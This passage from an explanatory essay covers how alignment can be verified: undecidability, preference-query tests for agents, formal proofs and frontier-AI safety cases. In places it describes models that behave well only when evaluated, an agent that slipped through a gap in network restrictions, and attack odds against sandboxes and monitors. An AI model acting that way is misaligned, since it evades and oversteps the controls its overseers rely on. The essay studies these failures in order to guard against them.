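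Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that finite, halting machines do not solve the problem. He concedes that exhaustive search can determine whether one fixed finite system is safe, although the search may be impossibly slow. But by Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem, no algorithm can decide, for every safety property written in first-order logic, whether it holds in all finite settings. So a developer who wants a guarantee for any hardware the system might run on can't rely on a general procedure.

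Gumbau Mezquita also considers systems that rewrite themselves. For a class of rewriting rules that make some safe programs unsafe, he proves that no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next rewrite will change its safety status. He concludes that only a system that has stopped changing what it computes can have a lasting certificate of safety.

This conclusion is too strong. Suppose a program answers every question with 0, and each rewrite adds 4 to its answer. The program never stops changing, but a one-line proof shows that its answers will always be even. This holds even if the same rewriting rule would make some other programs give odd answers. Gumbau Mezquita's theorem rules out a method that works for every program under the rule, but a designer who chooses both the program and the rule may be able to prove that the resulting sequence stays safe.

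### One proxy and one model

For a designer with one proxy and one model, identifiability is a more serious problem than undecidability. The designer has only rankings of some answers and records of behaviour in some tests. The proxy may depart from the objective on other answers, and the model may behave differently in other tests, without affecting any of this evidence. Repeating the same tests won't help, so the designer has to change the conditions or find another kind of evidence.

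Undecidability matters much less here, because the designer doesn't need a method that works for every program. A fixed model with a limited input length and running time can be checked exhaustively in principle, but doing so would take too much computation. The undecidability results also assume a precise safety property, such as approval by J, while the designer usually lacks a precise statement of the objective. The results matter more to anyone who wants to certify whatever model a developer submits, though even that person could use a verifier that sometimes returns "don't know".

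Neither argument makes refutation impossible. A confirmed failure in a test rules out every hypothesis on which the system never fails in that test, and the tester doesn't need to know which of the remaining hypotheses is true.

Undecidability creates a similar asymmetry between finding failures and ruling them out. If J always gives an answer, a tester can run a program on more and more inputs, allowing more time for each, and will eventually find any output that J rejects. But no method can confirm the absence of such outputs for every program that has none. The search may also take too long to be practical, and an evaluation-aware system may fail only in use. A reward model is often easier to refute than a policy, because the tester can write two answers, score both, and have a judge compare them without waiting for a system to produce them.

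## Assumptions under which a finite test can confirm a match

With strong enough assumptions, a single question can settle whether an agent will act on a designer's objective. Suppose an agent must choose between options A and B, whose values depend only on two known features. A has one unit of the first feature and none of the second, written (1, 0), and B is (0, 1). The designer's weights for the features are (2, 1), so A is worth 2 to the designer and B is worth 1. The agent also values options by weighting these features, but the tester doesn't know its weights (w₁, w₂).

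The tester asks the agent to choose between A and B. The agent prefers A exactly when w₁ > w₂, so its answer shows whether its weights meet that condition. Agents with weights (2, 1), (100, 3) or (0, −5) will all choose A, as the designer wants. An agent with equal weights has no preference and might choose B, so it fails. The test covers infinitely many possible agents, and the tester doesn't need to learn their weights.

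*Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) extends this idea to agents that act over many steps. The goal is a short set of questions, like a driving test, that a person could give to any agent.

### Exact and approximate alignment

A policy is ε-value aligned in an environment if, from every state, its expected true return is within ε of the best possible. Exact value alignment means ε = 0. ε-value alignment is a strict form of the regret standard, because good results in common states can't make up for a large loss in a rare one.

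For their main results, Brown and colleagues assume that the agent is rational, meaning it takes only actions that are optimal under some reward function R′. The aligned reward set contains every R′ whose optimal policies are all also optimal under the true reward R. A rational agent with a reward function in this set is exactly aligned, whichever of its optimal policies it follows. In the example, the set contains all weights with w₁ > w₂. It excludes the all-zero reward, which makes every policy optimal, including bad ones.

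Theorem 1 adds the assumption that both rewards are weighted sums of the same k known features. The tester works out which actions are optimal under R in each state. For each pair of an optimal action and a worse one, the tester calculates the difference in the discounted feature totals that they lead to. The agent's weights, applied to this difference, must give a positive number. "A or B?" checks one such inequality, w₁ − w₂ > 0. If the agent's weights satisfy every inequality, the agent is exactly aligned. The theorem covers four kinds of question:

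| What the tester can ask for | Number of questions |
|---|---|
| The agent's feature weights | 1 |
| The agent's reward for particular states | At most k |
| The returns the agent expects from particular states and actions | At most k(d + 1), where d is the largest number of states that one action can lead to |
| The agent's preferences between two courses of action | Grows with the logarithm of the precision required |

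Answers about rewards or expected returns give the tester a set of linear equations to solve for the weights. Preferences give inequalities directly.

Passing the test proves that an agent is aligned, but an aligned agent can still fail. Suppose the designer likes A and B equally and C less, while an agent ranks A first, C second and B last. The agent will always choose A, which suits the designer, but it fails because passing requires preferring both A and B to C.

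### Options that the test left out

A new option, D, has one unit of a third feature that the tester never listed. Written with three features, A is (1, 0, 0), B is (0, 1, 0) and D is (0, 0, 1). An agent with weights (2, 1, 5) values A at 2 and B at 1, so it passes the same question. It values D at 5, so it chooses D when that option becomes available. If the designer doesn't care about the third feature, D is worth 2 points less to the designer than A. Repeating the question can't reveal the problem, because neither A nor B contains the third feature. Asking "A or D?" would reveal it, but only a tester who knew about the feature would think to ask.

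An agent that passed the test can
choose wrongly when a new option is added, even if the option has no new feature. Let E be (0, 3), which the designer values at 3 and so prefers to A. An agent with weights (5, 1) passed the original test, but it values A at 5 and E at 3, so it chooses A. The original test established exact alignment only for a choice between A and B.

### Two environments that stand for all the others

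Theorem 2 of Brown and colleagues states that two specially built test environments can determine whether a rational agent is ε-aligned in every environment with the same states and the same true reward. The actions, transition probabilities, starting states and discount factor can differ, and the reward need not be a weighted sum of known features.

The tester rescales the true rewards so that the worst state is worth 0 and the best is worth 1. In every other state, the agent can either stay forever or take a gamble that leads permanently to the best state with probability α and otherwise to the worst. Staying is better when the state's rescaled reward is above α, and gambling is better when it is below. The agent's choice therefore shows how much it values the state relative to the best and worst states, which a simple ranking would not show.

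In one environment, the tester sets α slightly below each state's true value, so the agent should stay. In the other, α is slightly above, so the agent should gamble. If the agent does both in every state, each of its rescaled rewards is within a margin of the true one. The margin is

ε(1 − γ)/2.

An error of this size at every step changes a policy's return by at most ε/2. The agent may overrate its own policy and underrate the best policy, each by up to ε/2, so its policy's true return is at most ε below the best policy's.

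Suppose B, A and E are states in which the agent can stay, with true rewards of 1, 2 and 3 per step, or 0, 0.5 and 1 after rescaling. If γ is 0.9 and ε is 1, which is a tenth of the largest possible return, the margin is 0.05, so the gamble in state A leads to E with probability 0.45 in one environment and 0.55 in the other. The agent with weights (5, 1) refuses the gamble at 0.55 and fails. An agent with weights (1.2, 1) ranks the three states correctly, but its rescaled value for A is only 0.1, so it takes the gamble at 0.45 and also fails. An agent with weights (2.05, 1) values A at 0.525 and passes.

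The count of two queries is a little misleading, because each query requires the agent's whole policy. With a million states, the tester must collect about two million choices. If every possible prompt to a language model counts as a state, nobody could collect them all.

The theorem's proof divides by the difference between the agent's highest and lowest rewards, so it doesn't cover an agent that values every state equally. Any behavior is rational for such an agent, so it could make all the right choices in both tests and then behave arbitrarily elsewhere. The tester can exclude this case by requiring strict preferences. The margin also shrinks as the discount factor γ approaches 1. For the same ε, it is ten times smaller at γ = 0.99 than at γ = 0.9, so the tester has to choose in advance the largest γ that the guarantee should cover.

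### What happened in the experiments

In one of the gridworlds that Brown and colleagues used, an agent has to reach a goal on an island. It gains 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each ordinary cell and 50 for each water cell. Two preference questions were enough to verify any rational agent that shared the reward features: whether it would rather reach the goal than visit more ordinary cells, and whether it would rather cross ordinary cells than water.

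The researchers then generated 50 random environments for each grid size and number of features, and drew 50 random reward functions to create agents. Tests based on the agent's weights or preferences rejected every misaligned agent. Tests based only on the agent's actions in selected states sometimes passed one. One of these tests used states in which a wrong action would be especially harmful, and it required more questions as the grid grew, even when the reward function was no more complex. The reported accuracy is the share of misaligned agents that a test rejected, so it doesn't measure how often a test would reject an aligned agent.

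Brown and colleagues prove that no finite number of observed actions can establish exact alignment if the tester knows nothing else about the policy, even in a finite environment. For example, an agent that tosses a coin to choose between a right and a wrong action will choose correctly ten times in a row about once in 1,000 attempts. A tester who can read the exact action probabilities can determine whether the agent is exactly aligned by checking them in every state.

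A driving simulation tested a harder case, in which the human doesn't write down a reward function and only compares pairs of trajectories. A program with a hidden reward function stood in for the human. The researchers turned its answers into a test and tried the test on other reward functions, adjusting the sample so that about half were aligned. The best tests classified all of them correctly, and one of these used only six questions out of 100. Collecting more than 50 answers improved accuracy very little. But a reward function counted as aligned if it agreed with the hidden one on a much larger set of questions, drawn from over 1,000. The experiment therefore showed that a short questionnaire can replace a long one, but it didn't check how a car would drive.

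In a pilot study, the researchers answered the questions themselves, and accuracy peaked at 72 per cent. Guessing would have scored about 50 per cent, since they again aimed for a balanced sample. They labelled each reward function as aligned or not by looking at one trajectory it produced. They call this "unjustified", because it ignores situations that reasonable driving seldom reaches. Some of the apparent mistakes may therefore be errors in the labels.

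### Large neural networks

These guarantees rest on four assumptions:

- The agent is rational, so one reward function explains its choices both in the test and afterwards.
- The tester and the agent share a complete set of relevant features or, for Theorem 2, of states.
- The agent's answers are truthful or otherwise reveal what drives its choices.
- The tester can state the objective, or at least answer enough questions to pin it down.

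All four assumptions are doubtful for a large language model. Rationality lets a tester predict new choices from old ones, but if a model's choices change with the wording of a prompt, no single reward over the tasks themselves will predict them. The model's answers may not reveal its preferences, since what it writes about them can differ from what it does. A model that can tell when it is being evaluated may also behave well only in the test.

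Brown and colleagues regard the shared features as their biggest assumption. They point out that a feature can be arbitrarily complex, even the output of a deep network. This is a good answer to the objection that human values aren't simple weighted sums, but it doesn't show that the list of features is complete. They also cite methods by which a robot can notice that its features don't explain a person's input and ask for new ones. These methods would help only if the input involved the missing feature. In the example, a person could compare A and B any number of times without giving the agent a reason to ask about the third feature. Brown and colleagues reasonably add that a test with imperfect features may still be useful, but such a test no longer provides proof.

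The method fits reward models better than agents. A reward model is a function, so running it on any output gives exactly the reward it assigns to that output. Many reward models also end in a layer that takes a weighted sum of learned features, and a developer can read those weights. The developer still doesn't know what weights the designer would give those features, or whether the features include everything the designer cares about.

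### Fewer things to check

Designers can also make it possible to confirm a match by limiting what the system can do. If it can only choose among 20 fixed plans, people can compare all 190 pairs, much as they could compare the cleaning robot's eight plans. The guarantee then holds only if the software enforces the limit and people have judged the plans for the situations in which the system will use them. The limit also removes much of the reason to use a capable system, which may find a good plan that nobody thought to approve.

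A designer can set a safe limit on optimisation only if they know how closely the proxy and the objective agree. If use changes, a sample from past use is weak evidence of how closely the proxy will match the objective later.

### Proofs against a specification

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a written specification for every input in a stated range. Suppose an insulin pump gives a dose of

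max(0, 0.02 × (glucose − 120)) units

for glucose readings from 40 to 400. The dose never falls as the reading rises, so the largest dose is 0.02 × 280, or 5.6 units. This proves that the pump never gives more than 6 units for any reading in the range, without a single test.

A program can do something similar for a neural network. It starts with the range of each input and calculates, layer by layer, the range of values each unit can produce. These ranges are often too wide because the calculation doesn't account for how values depend on one another. If x is between 0 and 1, for example, calculating x − x from the ranges alone gives a range of −1 to 1, although the true answer is always 0. This error tends to grow over many layers, so the method may fail to prove that a large network is safe even if it is. More precise methods usually need more computation.

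*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) argues for pursuing such guarantees. Society already requires high safety standards for critical infrastructure, and AI systems may soon be at least as safety-critical. Above some threshold of risk or capability, developers should therefore have to provide evidence that justifies high confidence in a system's safety. The paper argues that research could plausibly deliver these guarantees while keeping the systems competitive. The case for evidence beyond testing is strong where the acceptable failure rate is very low, since Butler and Finelli's arithmetic shows that testing alone can't demonstrate such rates.

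In a 2024 discussion of how developers might argue for a system's safety, Anthropic considers it "probably infeasible" to guarantee real-world safety mathematically. One reason for doubt is that such a guarantee requires a mathematical model of the real world. The insulin proof covers only how the pump responds to the glucose sensor's reading, not whether the reading is accurate. If the sensor reads 300 when the patient's glucose is 100, the pump gives 3.6 units to someone who should get none under the pump's own rule, and the proof is still correct.

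A narrow guarantee, such as "no data leaves this computer network", is far easier to specify than a broad one, such as "the system does no harm". Proving the narrow guarantee would be valuable. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, recounts that in September 2026 an OpenAI agent got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. Trying to prove that the network was sealed might have exposed the gap beforehand, but only if the mathematical model of the network included the route the agent used.

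Even with a perfect model of the world, a proof that a system meets its specification does not show that the specification tracks the objective. The specification is in effect a proxy with only two scores, pass and fail. The same limit applies to the output filter that Melo and colleagues proposed.

A pump that never delivered insulin would satisfy the specification "never more than 6 units", but its patient could die. The designer could add a requirement that high glucose must fall below 180 within four hours. Proving that the pump meets this requirement would take a model of how patients respond to insulin, and the new specification would still permit a dose that is dangerous for someone about to exercise. Each added requirement rules out some bad behaviour, but only a person who knows what the patient needs can judge whether the specification is still missing something.

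A written specification does have an advantage over a learned reward model, because people can read it before anyone builds the system and look for behaviour that satisfies it without serving the objective. In this case, reading five words is enough to think of the pump that does nothing. Nobody can read a reward model's billions of parameters in the same way.

### Safety cases

A safety case combines several kinds of evidence in one argument. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) describe safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and note that safety-critical industries have long used them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes them as one way for developers of the most advanced systems to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. "Safe enough" here means that the system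 doesn't pose unacceptable risk, which is a weaker claim than a proof of alignment.

Anthropic suggests that a safety case should ideally bound the probability of catastrophe. A simple version might assume that a model attempts a serious attack in one training run in 1,000, that its sandbox (an isolated computing environment) fails to contain one attempt in 100, and that a monitor misses one attempt in 20. If the two safeguards fail independently, an attack succeeds undetected in one run in 2 million. If the monitor misses every attempt that escapes the sandbox, perhaps because neither safeguard covers a particular network route, the rate is one in 100,000, which is 20 times as high. The argument is useful partly because the independence assumption is explicit, so a critic can challenge it.

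On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls the safety case standard an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

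The proposal includes direct work on proxies. Developers would use AI agents and human reviewers to find faulty training environments, penalise attempts to exploit the tests, and track whether models recognise that someone is testing them. But it doesn't require proof that the reward matches the objective. Containment and monitoring are meant to limit the damage if the two differ. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model advances to the next stage. The company also says it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so it relies heavily on security and sandboxing during research.

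Under the September guidelines, according to 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a member of another team must write a dissenting report that looks for weaknesses in the safety case, and the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review it, and each of them can veto the run. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, a plan to pause all affected runs takes effect.

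The dissenting report is a good safeguard because it gives someone the job of refuting the argument. But its author and the leaders with a veto all work for the company that wants to train the model, so much depends on the access and independence of the auditors the guidelines also provide for. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the model's later use inside or outside the company. thezvi doubts the guidelines would be enough, but thinks they would be far ahead of current practice if OpenAI fully implements them.

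OpenAI later extended the idea to the whole industry. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports a proposal that companies should demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever their models are about to cross a set capability threshold. The proposal would base the thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the continuation of a text, and on other evaluations. It leaves open who would enforce the requirement.

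Perplexity is itself a proxy for capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that it is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Two models could therefore have the same perplexity even though one is much more capable, and a threshold based on perplexity alone would require the same safeguards for both.
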